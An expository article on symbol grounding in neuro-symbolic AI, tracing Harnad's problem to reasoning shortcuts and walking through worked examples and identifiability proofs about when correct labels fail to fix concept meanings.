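# Symbol grounding in neuro-symbolic AI and the problem of reasoning shortcuts

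## Harnad's question and the networks that must answer it

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which draws conclusions from explicit rules. In a typical system, a network turns an image into symbols, such as "red light" or "pedestrian", and written rules turn those symbols into a decision, such as "stop". Engineers like this design because they can read the rules, and because a network that has learned to recognise red lights for one task should be useful in another. Both advantages depend on symbol grounding, the connection between a symbol and the things in the world it should stand for. If a car's network outputs "red light" whenever it sees a pedestrian, the car will still stop correctly for pedestrians, but it will report the wrong reason for stopping.

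Errors of this kind are called reasoning shortcuts, and researchers have studied them formally for only a few years. The question of how a symbol comes to mean anything is much older, and its standard statement in AI is a 1990 paper by the psychologist Stevan Harnad.

### The room and the dictionary

Harnad was arguing against the view that thinking is the manipulation of symbols. The best-known form of that view was Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis of 1976. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that a suitably organised system of physical symbols is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence.

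Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, described such a system as a set of arbitrary tokens, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer, together with explicit rules for combining them. The rules operate only on the shapes of the tokens. A rule that turns "P and Q" into "P" works whatever P and Q are about, even if they are about nothing. An observer can still give every token a meaning so that the whole system makes sense. Harnad asked where these meanings come from. If the observer supplies them, they are "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", and the system is not a model of what goes on in those heads.

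He took his first illustration from the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and instructions in English. The instructions tell him which characters to hand back in response to which others, and he identifies the characters only by their shapes. After some practice his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks in the room, so it does not understand Chinese either.

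Harnad illustrates the problem with someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary alone, where every entry leads only to more characters. He thought this difficult but possible for someone learning Chinese as a second language, because codebreakers manage something similar by drawing on a language they already know and on their experience of the world. A purely symbolic machine is in the position of a learner with no first language, for whom the dictionary and, Harnad added, the entire body of Chinese literature would be useless.

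The two thought experiments are similar, but Searle and Harnad drew different conclusions from them. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, Searle was arguing against both symbolic programs and neural networks, while Harnad was arguing only against symbolic programs and believed that a hybrid of the two could solve the problem. They also responded differently to the suggestion of adding a camera. Searle replied that the camera would only pass more characters into the room, and that he would not even know they came from a camera. Harnad objected that people who talked of connecting a symbol system to the world "in the right way" had skipped the hard part. He thought that distinguishing horses from everything else was most of the problem, and that it required a mechanism.

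### Harnad's proposal

The mechanism Harnad sketched starts from two human abilities. People can discriminate, judging whether two views of a horse are the same or different and by how much. They can also identify, giving the same name to every horse and withholding it from mules. Harnad proposed that discrimination uses iconic representations, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on the senses. These copies do not help with identification, because there are far too many of them and they blend into one another. Identification needs a filter that keeps only the features that distinguish members of a category from things they might be confused with. Harnad called the filter's output a categorical representation, and thought that people learn most of these representations from experience.

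The names of these learned categories are the elementary symbols. Other symbols can then get their grounding from these. Harnad's example is "zebra", defined as "horse" and "stripes". Someone who has learned to recognise horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra could name one the first time they saw it, from the definition alone.

Harnad proposed using neural networks, then usually called connectionist models, for the learning. The network would receive the sensory copies "paired with feedback indicating their names" and adjust its weights until it named them correctly. His two tests of success were whether the system met the formal definition of a symbol system and whether it could discriminate, identify and describe the objects its symbols referred to. He conceded that passing both would not guarantee subjective meaning.

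In a footnote to the same paper, Harnad considered an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which people might have first attached the word "gold" to fool's gold. This did not trouble Harnad much, because later experience could separate the two and people would revise the features they used to identify gold. His optimism depends on people having that later experience and on its being relevant to the name.

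### From image to label

A neuro-symbolic predictor looks much like Harnad's hybrid. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the field by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), describes it as a neural network followed by an inference layer. The network $f$, called the concept extractor, takes a raw input $x$ and returns probabilities for a set of concepts, which are symbols that each have finitely many values. The inference layer $\beta$ then applies rules $K$ to the concepts to obtain the label $y$, the final answer.

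Their running example is a simplified version of BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images labeled with driving decisions. The concepts are "red light", "pedestrian" and "green light", each present or absent. The label is "stop" or "go", and the rule is that the car stops if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light.

The other standard example is MNIST addition. MNIST is a large public collection of handwritten digits. The system sees two of its images, say a 4 and a 5, and the training data give only the sum, 9. The concepts are the two digits and the rule is ordinary addition. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, introduced the task to show that a network could learn to read digits without labels for the individual images. They used a shared extractor, a single digit-reading network applied to each image separately. Their system learned faster and scored higher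 than a conventional network that classified the joined pair of images as one of the 19 possible sums. After training on single-digit addition, it could add three-digit numbers with only a small change to the rules, which the conventional network could not do.

This kind of training is label supervision, in which the training signal depends only on the final answer and not on whether the concepts are correct. The alternative, concept supervision, requires someone to mark every pedestrian and red light in the training images. Marconato and colleagues say most systems do without it because this work is expensive.

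Harnad's proposal differs in that his network is given the name "horse" when it is shown a horse, whereas in MNIST addition the network is never given the label "four" for an image of a four. His scheme grounds "horse" and "stripes" first, then uses them to ground "zebra". Label supervision reverses this order, as if a child were told only which animals were zebras and had to work out from that which of their features was "horse" and which was "stripes".

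DeepProbLog's design also differs from the one Harnad proposed. Harnad wanted no separate symbolic module, and he criticised people who imagined one that only had to be connected to sensors. DeepProbLog comes close to what he criticised. Manhaeve and colleagues write that its logical and neural sides each treat the other as a black box. Programmers choose the symbols and write the rules before training begins, and the network must then learn what the symbols mean.

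### Four ways of using the rules

Researchers on reasoning shortcuts have concentrated on four designs, which differ in where the rules enter. One dashcam image can serve for all of them. Suppose the extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2, and treats the two as independent. ("Green light" plays no part, since the rule never mentions it. For the same reason label supervision places no constraint on that concept at all.)

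Probabilistic predictors, of which DeepProbLog is the best known, add up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that the rules allow for a given label:

$$p(y \mid x; K) = \sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\{(c, y) \models K\}\; p(c \mid x)$$

Here $c$ runs over the combinations of concept values, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when $c$ and $y$ satisfy $K$ and 0 otherwise. The general formula also divides by a normalising constant, which equals 1 when each combination fixes a single label. For this image, the sum has four candidate terms.

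| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Label under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| present | absent | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| absent | present | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| absent | absent | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The first three add up to 0.92. The car goes only when both concepts are absent, so the probability of "stop" can be calculated more quickly as 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Training adjusts the extractor to raise the probability of the correct label. Every step of the sum is differentiable, so the correction can pass back through the rules into the network. The sum can double in length with each additional yes-or-no concept. To limit this growth, DeepProbLog compiles the rules into a compact circuit that reuses shared parts of the calculation.

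The Semantic Loss turns the rules into a penalty. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, defined it as the negative logarithm of the probability that a random draw from the network's outputs satisfies the rules. They proved that, up to a constant factor, no other function meets a short list of natural requirements. Engineers add the penalty, with some weight, to their existing loss. In one of the original experiments, the only rule was that an image belongs to exactly one of ten digit classes. With 100 labelled MNIST images and the rest unlabelled, the penalty raised a plain network's accuracy from about 78% to about 98%. The rule doesn't specify which class is which, so the network could learn the class names only from the 100 labels. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, the network outputs both concepts and label, and the penalty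 pushes the two into agreement. For the dashcam image with the label "stop", the penalty is −log 0.92, the same as the probabilistic predictor's loss. Unlike that predictor, a network trained with the Semantic Loss doesn't use the rules after training, so its new answers are not guaranteed to obey them.

Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, which replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Each logical connective becomes an arithmetic operation. In the usual version, "and" is multiplication and "$a$ or $b$" is $a + b - ab$, which for the dashcam image again gives 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.92. Training minimises the gap between this value and 1. At test time the system takes the most probable combination of concepts, here a red light and no pedestrian, and picks the label that best satisfies the rules. This avoids the long sum, but fuzzy truth differs from probability when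 a concept occurs twice. "Red light or red light" has a fuzzy truth of 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.99, although it means the same as "red light", which has a fuzzy truth of 0.9. Marconato and colleagues list this sensitivity to wording among the method's drawbacks, along with a greater tendency to get stuck in poor solutions during training.

Abductive Learning works backwards from the answer. The extractor makes its best guess at the concepts, and a reasoning procedure then searches the combinations that yield the correct label under the rules for the one closest to that guess. The extractor trains on this combination as if a person had annotated it. If the extractor reads two digits as 4 and 4 but the true sum is 9, changing one digit gives either 4 and 5 or 5 and 4, and the choice between them depends on how closeness is measured. The reasoning step needs no derivatives, so the rules can stay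 in ordinary logic. For the dashcam image, the best guess already implies "stop", so the procedure returns it unchanged as the extractor's training target.

### The right answer from the wrong symbols

If the extractor swaps the two concepts, giving 0.2 to "red light" and 0.9 to "pedestrian" for the same image, the probability of "stop" is still 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92. The probabilistic loss, the semantic penalty and the fuzzy truth value are also unchanged. Abductive Learning starts from a different guess, a pedestrian and no red light, but this guess also implies "stop", so the procedure accepts it and trains the network to repeat it. The same holds for every other image, so an extractor that always swaps pedestrians and red lights gets the same labels and the same loss as one that identifies them correctly.

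The gradient, which determines how the network changes, does not help. With the original figures, a small increase in "red light" raises the probability of "stop" by 0.8 times as much, and a small increase in "pedestrian" raises it by only 0.1 times as much. The gradient is therefore eight times larger for the concept that already has the higher probability. If the two probabilities are swapped, "pedestrian" gets the larger gradient. So on an image like this, training tends to reinforce whichever reading the network started with. Manhaeve and colleagues work through a coin game with the same two probabilities joined by "or", and their derivatives, 0.4 and 0.05, have the same ratio.

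Marconato and colleagues also describe a case without an exchange, in which a car's "red light" concept activates for both red lights and pedestrians, and its "pedestrian" concept never activates. The label is still right for every possible scene. Both errors can occur even when the rules are correct and the data has no noise. The inference layer would compute the same answers if the programmer had written "squiggle" instead of "pedestrian" in $K$. Marconato and colleagues suggest that programmers tend to overlook this because, in ordinary logic programming, the programmer supplies both the names and their meanings, so the two match.

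A similar trick works with handwritten digits. Suppose a toy version of MNIST addition has two training examples, a 4 and a 5 that sum to 9, and a 3 and a 2 that sum to 5. A network that reads each digit correctly fits both examples, but so does one that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4.

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), an extended account of that system, reports an experiment that produced reasoning shortcuts before they had that name. Two networks learned from synthetic pictures of two coins, with labels that recorded only whether the coins showed the same side. Four solutions fit these labels, since either network can classify either coin and "heads" can stand for either side, provided both networks use it the same way. Of 100 runs, 56 found no solution, 11 found the intended one and 33 found one of the other three. The intended solution therefore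 made up a quarter of the solutions found, the share expected from choosing among the four at random. When 10 examples that also gave the side of one coin were added, 92% of runs found the intended solution. The task was small and deliberately ambiguous, with 100 training pictures, so these rates are weak evidence about larger systems.

The same work includes a simplified poker game in which 4 of 10 runs went wrong. In some, the networks swapped queens and aces, and in others they read both queens and kings as kings. Those runs are weaker evidence, because swapping queens and aces ought to change the odds of some hands. The mistake should therefore have made the networks fit the labels less well, and training may have settled on a poor solution.

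Marconato and colleagues informally define a reasoning shortcut as a case where a neuro-symbolic predictor gets its labels right, in keeping with the rules, but grounds its concepts incorrectly. Their formal definition compares each concept's true value with its predicted value. A shortcut does no harm if only the labels matter. Harnad made a similar allowance in 1990, when he wrote that a machine doesn't need intrinsic meaning if its symbols already serve their purpose. Shortcuts cause problems when someone relies on the symbols themselves. If an ambulance service used the car with the exchanged concepts and added a rule letting it pass red lights in an emergency, the car would then drive on when there were pedestrians in the road, because it classifies them as red lights.

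Machine-learning researchers already used the word "shortcut" for a different failure. A network that learns to recognise cows from photographs taken mostly in pastures may come to respond to the grass. Grass is a spurious cue, a feature that happens to accompany the label in the training data, and the network gives the wrong label when the cue is missing, as with a cow on a beach. Testing the network on enough photographs of cows on beaches will expose the fault, and training it on them may cure it. In a reasoning shortcut, the mistake occurs between the image and the rules, and the labels stay correct. More varied data sometimes helps with this too. In the toy digit task, a third example with a 2 and a 4 that sum to 6 would rule out the false reading, which turns them into 4 and 3, with a sum of 7. In the driving task, even a training set with every combination of lights and pedestrians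 would leave the exchange undetected, because the rule gives both extractors the same label each time.

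## Proofs that correct labels do not fix the meaning of symbols

The exchange of pedestrians and red lights follows from a general theorem. If the rules give several concept combinations the same label, an extractor can get every label right with the wrong concepts, and more data of the same kind will not reveal the mistake. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. The concept extractor $f$ is often not identifiable from labels alone.

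Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues proved an early version of this result in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), a study of systems that learn one task after another. In a simplified version of one of their tasks, the system predicts whether two objects have the same colour. The first set of images contains only grey and red objects, and the second contains only green and blue ones. A network that classifies green as grey and blue as red can label both sets correctly with only two colour concepts. If a later image showed a green object next to a grey one, the network would wrongly predict that they have the same colour.

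### An idealised learner

The proofs need an exact account of where the training data come from. They distinguish the true concept values, $g$, from the predicted ones, $c$. For a dashcam image, $g$ records whether the scene really contains a red light and whether it contains a pedestrian.

The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues sets out three assumptions. The first, completeness, is that the label depends on the image only through the true concepts, and that the rules $K$ describe this dependence correctly. The second, extrapolability, is that each image determines exactly one true combination of concept values. The third, determinism, is that each combination has exactly one label, as two digits have exactly one sum. Together they imply that there is a true extractor $f^*$ and a true inference layer $\beta^*$, and that the correct label for an image $x$ is $\beta^*(f^*(x))$.

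Earlier papers stated the second assumption differently. They described a process that generates an image from the concepts and irrelevant "style", such as handwriting, and assumed that one could reverse this process to recover the concepts from the image.

The remaining idealisations are that the learner has unlimited data and finds the best possible solution, that its inference layer $\beta$ agrees with $\beta^*$ whenever the concepts are certain, and that its network can represent any function from images to concept probabilities.

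Most of these assumptions favor the system. Real systems have noisy labels, incomplete rules and imperfect training, so a negative result that holds without these problems is stronger. The exception is the assumption of an unrestricted network, which can represent every possible misreading of the symbols. The counts below depend heavily on that assumption.

These results all assume that the symbols have correct meanings. In an appendix to the continual-learning paper, Marconato and colleagues write that, strictly speaking, only the true concept distribution has the correct semantics. They also allow a looser standard, under which an extractor is correct if its most probable concepts match the true ones on every input. An extractor that assigns "red light" a probability of 0.9 when the light is red meets the looser standard but not the strict one. Neither standard explains why "red light"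 should mean red lights. The theorems address only whether training will recover the intended meanings.

### Why more data does not help

Probabilistic predictors learn by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the network to make the correct labels as probable as possible. According to the theorem in the continual-learning paper, the likelihood reaches its maximum exactly when, for every training example, the extractor puts all its probability on concept combinations that, together with the correct label, satisfy the rules.

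The proof uses the determinism assumption, under which a label's probability is the total probability of the combinations that produce it. This total cannot exceed 1. In the earlier dashcam example, the extractor gave a total of 0.92 to the three combinations that mean "stop" and 0.08 to the fourth. Training can improve the fit only by moving the 0.08 to those three, and the likelihood is highest when their probabilities add up to 1. The extractor reaches this maximum whether it puts all the probability on "red light only", puts it all on "pedestrian only", or divides it among the three in any other way.

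The overview restates the condition as an equation that must hold for almost every input:

$$\beta(f(x)) = \beta^*(f^*(x))$$

The extractor appears only inside $\beta$. If every label came from a single combination, one could invert $\beta$ on both sides and conclude that $f = f^*$. This step fails when two combinations share a label. For example, suppose $\beta^*$ maps two different outputs of the true extractor to the same label. An extractor that gives the second output wherever the true one gives the first, and otherwise matches it, still reaches the maximum likelihood even though some of its concepts are wrong.

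More data usually helps because a wrong hypothesis eventually mislabels some example. The altered extractor gives the correct label for every image that can occur, so more data cannot rule it out. This is why *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term "reasoning shortcut" for wrong concepts that reach the maximum likelihood. Wrong concepts with a lower likelihood are an ordinary training problem, which better optimisation or more examples can in principle fix.

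This failure is normal with an unrestricted network, because whenever there are more concept combinations than labels, at least two combinations must share a label. The driving task has four combinations of red light and pedestrian but only two labels, and MNIST addition has 100 pairs of digits but only 19 sums. The theorem shows that the right reading of the concepts fits the labels no better than some wrong reading does, but not that training will end in a wrong one.

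### From networks to remappings

Knowing how many wrong solutions there are and what they look like is more useful than knowing only that they exist. Counting networks would not work, because networks with quite different weights can misinterpret their inputs in the same way. The counting paper by Marconato and colleagues therefore counts these misinterpretations instead.

The tool is the concept remapping, written $\alpha$, a function from the true concept values to the predicted ones. To compute it for a true combination $g$, take all the images in which $g$ holds and average the extractor's outputs:

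$$\alpha(g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^*(x \mid g)}\,[f(x)]$$

If the extractor is correct, $\alpha$ is the identity, which returns each combination unchanged. For the extractor that swaps the two driving concepts, $\alpha$ swaps "red light only" and "pedestrian only" and leaves "both" and "neither" unchanged.

These remappings are deterministic, meaning that each true combination always becomes the same predicted combination. An average of probability distributions can put all its probability on one combination only if every distribution in the average does, so a deterministic remapping determines the extractor's output for every image in the training distribution. When a remapping is not deterministic, extractors with different outputs can share it. For example, an extractor that confidently reads half of the red lights as pedestrians, perhaps the ones at night, and the rest correctly has the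 same $\alpha$ as one that assigns 50% to "red light" and 50% to "pedestrian" for every red light.

The number of deterministic shortcuts is

$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\Big\{ \bigwedge_{g \in \mathrm{supp}(G)} \beta^*(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \Big\} \;-\; 1$$

Here the sum is over $\mathcal{A}$, the set of deterministic remappings that the network can express. The condition $\beta^*(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g)$ means that the label inferred from the misread concepts matches the correct label for the true combination $g$. The symbol $\bigwedge$ is a logical "and" over the support, $\mathrm{supp}(G)$, the set of true combinations that occur in the training data. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ therefore equals 1 only for a remapping that keeps every one of these labels correct. Subtracting 1 removes the identity, which always meets this condition.

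The 2023 version of the formula lacks the final subtraction. It counts all the deterministic solutions, including the correct one, so shortcuts exist when the count exceeds one. The overview by Marconato and colleagues subtracts the correct solution but still states that a task admits shortcuts when the count is "greater than 1", which is probably a leftover from the older formula. With the subtraction, any count above zero means that at least one shortcut exists, so the stated threshold misses tasks that have exactly one.

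The formula contains nothing about which of the four neuro-symbolic designs is in use. All four tolerate the exchange of red lights and pedestrians, and the same holds for every deterministic shortcut. For each training image, its single predicted combination satisfies the rules together with the correct label, which leaves none of the four training methods anything to correct. Switching from one design to another therefore cannot remove a deterministic shortcut. (The overview's equations do not strictly cover the Semantic Loss, which has no separate inference stage, but its deterministic shortcuts are the same.)

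### Three tasks, counted by hand

For small tasks, the remappings that keep the labels correct can be counted by hand. If the network is unrestricted and the training data contain every combination, a remapping keeps the labels correct as long as it moves each combination to one with the same label. When $M$ combinations share a label, each has $M$ possible destinations, so there are $M^M$ ways to assign them. Multiplying these numbers over all the labels gives the total.

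Suppose the label is "stop" when there is a pedestrian or a red light, and "go" otherwise. These two yes-or-no concepts make four combinations, and each can map to any of the four, so there are $4^4 = 256$ remappings. Only "neither" has the label "go", so it must map to itself to keep its label correct. The other three combinations all have the label "stop", and each can map to any of the three, so $3^3 = 27$ remappings keep every label correct. One of these changes nothing, and the other 26 are shortcuts. Five of the shortcuts rearrange the three "stop" combinations, including the one that swaps red lights and pedestrians. The other 21 merge at least two combinations, including one that maps all three "stop" combinations to "red light only".

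Adding the third concept, "green light", greatly increases the number of remappings that keep the labels correct if the rule ignores it. There are now eight combinations, two for "go" and six for "stop", which allow $2^2 \times 6^6 = 186{,}624$ such remappings.

In the XOR task, the label is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Each label comes from two combinations, so $2^2 \times 2^2 = 16$ of the 256 remappings preserve the labels, and 15 of those are shortcuts. One shortcut maps (1, 1) to (0, 0) and (1, 0) to (0, 1) and leaves the other two combinations unchanged.

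A shared extractor reads each bit separately with the same network, so it has only four deterministic options: read both values correctly, swap them, always output 0, or always output 1. The last two make the bits look equal every time, so they mislabel every pair that differs. Swapping reads every bit wrong but still gets every label right, because flipping both bits doesn't change whether they differ. This is the only shortcut, so the count is exactly 1, and a reader who took the overview's printed threshold literally would wrongly call the task safe.

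For this case, the overview allows each position its own map, which gives 16 candidates instead of four. The answer is the same, since flipping only one of the two bits would reverse the label. With three bits and a shared extractor, there is no shortcut, because the label is the parity of the bits and flipping all three changes it.

**MNIST addition with two examples.** The toy training set from earlier contains a 4 and a 5 that sum to 9, and a 3 and a 2 that sum to 5. With a shared extractor, the readings of the 4 and the 5 must add up to 9, so there are ten possible ordered pairs, from (0, 9) to (9, 0). The readings of the 3 and the 2 must add up to 5, so there are six. The two choices are independent, so $10 \times 6 = 60$ assignments fit the labels, and all but the correct one are shortcuts, which leaves 59.

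The overview then adds two examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8. The first forces the network to read 5 correctly, because no other digit doubled makes 10. The network must then read 4 correctly to get the sum of 9, 3 to get the sum of 8, and 2 to get the sum of 5. Either new example alone would have removed most of the shortcuts, but not all.

| Training examples | Assignments that fit | Shortcuts |
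|---|---|---|
| 4+5=9, 3+2=5 | 60 | 59 |
| 4+5=9, 3+2=5, 5+5=10 | 6 | 5 |
| 4+5=9, 3+2=5, 5+3=8 | 6 | 5 |
| 4+5=9, 3+2=5, 5+5=10, 5+3=8 | 1 | 0 |

These figures cover only 2, 3, 4 and 5, the digits that appear in training. The other six are unconstrained, so each could be read in ten ways. If a wrong reading of an unseen digit also counts as a shortcut, as it does under the overview's formal definition, the first row becomes 60 million assignments and the last row becomes a million, even though its four examples fix the meanings of the training digits.

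The count can't be done by hand for larger tasks. With $k$ yes-or-no concepts there are $2^k$ combinations, and an unrestricted network can remap them in $(2^k)^{2^k}$ ways. The full version of BDD-OIA has 21 such concepts, so the number of remappings has more than 13 million digits. Software can estimate the count for some larger tasks.

### Four places to intervene

The counting paper derives the causes of shortcuts from the four things that can change the formula's value: the rules, the support, the training objective and the range of functions the network can express.

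The rules enter through $\beta^*$, and Marconato and colleagues regard them as the main factor. The overview compares two tasks that have the same pair of yes-or-no concepts, $C_1$ and $C_2$, but different rules. If the label is $2C_1 + C_2$, each combination of concepts gives a different value (0, 1, 2 or 3), so there is no shortcut. If the label is "$C_1$ or $C_2$", there are 26 shortcuts, as in the driving example. A label that records only whether to stop may be all a driver needs, but the reason for stopping cannot be recovered from it.

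The rule "stop for pedestrians or red lights" is correct, and changing it to make the concepts learnable would require labels that nobody needs for driving.

The support determines how many equations each remapping must satisfy. Adding a combination to the training data can remove shortcuts but never create one. Suppose the driving data contain no scene with both a red light and a pedestrian. "Neither" must still map to itself, and the two remaining "stop" combinations can each still map to any of three combinations. The missing combination can now map to any of the four, including "neither", so $1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 4 = 36$ remappings fit, up from 27. Of the 35 that are shortcuts, three give the right concepts for every combination in the training data and the wrong ones only for the missing combination.

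Even when the training data cover every combination, 26 shortcuts remain in the driving task and 15 in XOR with an unrestricted network. Collecting more images then adds no new equations, so removing the remaining shortcuts requires a different remedy.

The training objective determines which remappings count as optimal. The formula as written admits any remapping that keeps the labels correct, because the likelihood measures only the labels. Engineers can add requirements to the objective, for instance that a second network reconstruct the image from the predicted concepts and a separate description of its style. Under idealised conditions, this rules out remappings that merge two concepts, because if a 2 and a 5 have both become a 4, the second network has no way to determine which one to redraw. In the toy digit task, 24 of the 60 assignments merge two digits in this way. Of the remaining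 36, one is correct and 35 are shortcuts that give each digit a distinct name but get at least one name wrong.

Annotations work more directly. If someone labels both concepts in the scenes that have a red light and no pedestrian, the objective forces the model to map that combination to its true value. The number of remappings that fit the driving example then drops from 27 to $3 \times 3 = 9$. Eight of these are still shortcuts, and they affect only the scenes that nobody annotated.

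The network's architecture determines $\mathcal{A}$, the list of candidates in the sum. In the XOR task, the shared extractor reduces the number of shortcuts from 15 to one without new data or annotation. It works because the input comes in separate pieces, so the network can process each bit without access to the other. Researchers call an extractor disentangled when each predicted concept depends only on its own true counterpart.

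Disentanglement would solve the driving task. If the "red light" output could depend only on red lights and the "pedestrian" output only on pedestrians, there would be 16 candidate mappings, and only the identity would fit. But lights and pedestrians appear in the same frame, so an engineer cannot give the network one without the other. Hiding the right part of the image from each output would already require recognising pedestrians. The restriction is easy to impose for digits because someone has already split the input into one image per concept.

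This also explains why MNIST addition can succeed despite the theorem about shared labels. The theorem applies to a network that sees both digits together and can represent any function of the pair. A shared extractor trained on the full data has no shortcut, because the data include each digit paired with itself, and the sum of two equal digits identifies the digit. Each sum still has the same number of possible pairs, but the extractor cannot misread digits and still get every sum right.

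### Extractors that hedge

The count so far covers only deterministic remappings, which give each concept a single reading. An extractor can also split its probability between readings, for example by assigning every reason to stop a probability of one half for "red light" and one half for "both". Reducing the deterministic count to zero would be of limited use if these shortcuts could remain.

Marconato and colleagues proved that, for probabilistic predictors under the three assumptions, the maximum-likelihood solutions are exactly the mixtures of deterministic solutions. If there are at least two deterministic solutions, there are therefore infinitely many solutions in total. If the identity is the only deterministic solution, it is the only solution.

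The second half of that statement needs a qualification, because DeepProbLog treats the concepts as independent. A 50/50 mixture of "red light only" and "pedestrian only" always implies "stop", but the concepts in it are dependent, since exactly one is present each time. An extractor that treats them as independent can only give each a probability of 0.5, which leaves a 0.25 probability that neither is present. The probability of "stop" then falls to 0.75, so DeepProbLog cannot represent the mixture as a solution. Logic Tensor Networks also penalise giving each concept a value of 0.5, since their "or" gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. Both systems can represent a mixture of "red light only" and "red light and pedestrian", because the red light is certain and only the pedestrian is in doubt.

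To extend the guarantee beyond probabilistic logic, one needs a condition on the inference layer. The overview takes it from a 2025 paper by Samuele Bortolotti and colleagues, who named it extremality. Let $c$ and $c'$ be two concept combinations with different most probable labels, and let $\lambda$ be any number strictly between 0 and 1. The layer satisfies extremality if

$$\max_y \beta\big(\lambda c + (1-\lambda)c'\big)_y \;<\; \max\Big(\max_y \beta(c)_y,\; \max_y \beta(c')_y\Big)$$

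The condition requires that when an extractor splits its probability between two readings that imply different labels, the most probable label is less probable than it would be under the better of the two readings alone. For example, if an extractor gives 0.7 to the digits 0 and 1 and 0.3 to the digits 0 and 2, a probabilistic layer gives 0.7 to the sum 1 and 0.3 to the sum 2. The condition holds because the larger probability is 0.7, whereas either reading alone would have given its sum a probability of 1.

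A layer that used only the most probable combination would violate this condition. An extractor that assigned 51% probability to the right digits and 49% to the wrong ones would then get every label right with full confidence, so training would not improve it. Such an extractor isn't strictly correct, and it can exist in a task with no deterministic shortcuts.

The overview states a theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues for the case of fixed rules. If the three data assumptions hold, the inference layer satisfies extremality, and there are no deterministic shortcuts, then every predictor that attains maximum likelihood has recovered the true extractor.

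In outline, the proof has two steps. First, the best possible predictor assigns probability 1 to each correct label. Under extremality, it cannot do this while splitting its probability between readings that imply different labels, so all its probability is on readings that imply the correct one. Second, for each true combination, choose any reading that still has some probability. These choices form a deterministic remapping that keeps every label correct. If any choice differed from the truth, the remapping would be a deterministic shortcut and the count would not be zero, so the truth is the only reading left. The second step requires that the network can express this remapping, which holds for an unrestricted network and for a shared extractor.

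According to the overview, probabilistic predictors and the Semantic Loss satisfy extremality, and so do Logic Tensor Networks if their fuzzy operators come from the standard families. The other requirement, having zero deterministic shortcuts, is harder to meet. With full support and an unrestricted network, the product of the $M^M$ terms equals 1 only when every label comes from a single combination, so that the labels already amount to concept annotations. The theorem becomes useful when something else, such as a shared extractor or a second task, has already reduced the number of shortcuts, because the engineer then doesn't have to check the infinitely many hedged solutions separately.

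### Outside the assumptions

The proofs say less about systems that break their assumptions, and most real systems break at least one.

When labels are noisy, the true concepts no longer determine the label. Suppose drivers stop in 30% of the cases where a pedestrian is standing well back from the kerb, and the true concept is "no pedestrian on the road". An extractor fits these labels best by assigning probability 0.3 to some combination of concepts that implies "stop" and 0.7 to "neither", even though nothing about the scene is uncertain. No deterministic reading fits as well. Marconato and colleagues proved that without determinism there can be hedged solutions that are not mixtures of deterministic ones, and that these may be the only solutions. Reducing the number of deterministic shortcuts to zero then guarantees nothing about the hedged solutions.

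An incomplete set of concepts is more damaging. If cars in the data also stop for stop signs, but the rules mention only pedestrians and red lights, then correctly reading a scene with a stop sign and an otherwise clear road implies "go", while the label is "stop". To fit the label, the network must report a pedestrian or a red light that isn't there. In the tasks counted above, the correct concepts were always among the best solutions, and the difficulty was that other solutions were equally good. Here the labels push the network away from the correct concepts. The identity no longer passes the test inside the formula, so subtracting 1 for it makes no sense. The formula also assumes that the programmer wrote the rules correctly. Systems that learn their rules can also fail in other ways.

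Extrapolability fails when images are ambiguous. If a pedestrian is half hidden behind a van, even an ideal observer may be unsure, and the true extractor's output should then be uncertain too. The remapping for a correct extractor is no longer exactly the identity, so the formula distinguishes less clearly between the right reading and the wrong ones.

Assuming perfect optimisation also limits the results, which describe the best solutions but not how training reaches one. In the coin experiment of Manhaeve and colleagues, 56 of 100 runs found no solution. Analysing networks that stop short of the maximum requires bounding the concept error in terms of the label error.

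For the same reason, the count does not give a probability. The 27 solutions of the driving task are not equally likely, because the starting weights, the architecture and the look of the images make some readings easier to reach than others. A small red disc may be easier for a network to detect than people of every size and posture, or one detector for both may be easier to learn than two. Training could therefore end in a shortcut more often on a task that has only one than on a task that has thousands. Measuring how often this happens requires training runs.

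## Proofs about what can be learned from limited data

In practice, a network trains on limited data and still gets some labels wrong. The infinite-data results compare only perfect predictors, so they do not show whether a system with 99% correct labels also has mostly correct concepts. Researchers have studied this question using statistical learning theory, which bounds a model's error on new data based on its performance on a finite sample.

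### The gap between two losses

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, compared two losses. The concept risk is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the extractor gives to the true combination of concepts. The label risk is the same average for the correct label. Subtracting one from the other gives the shortcut risk:

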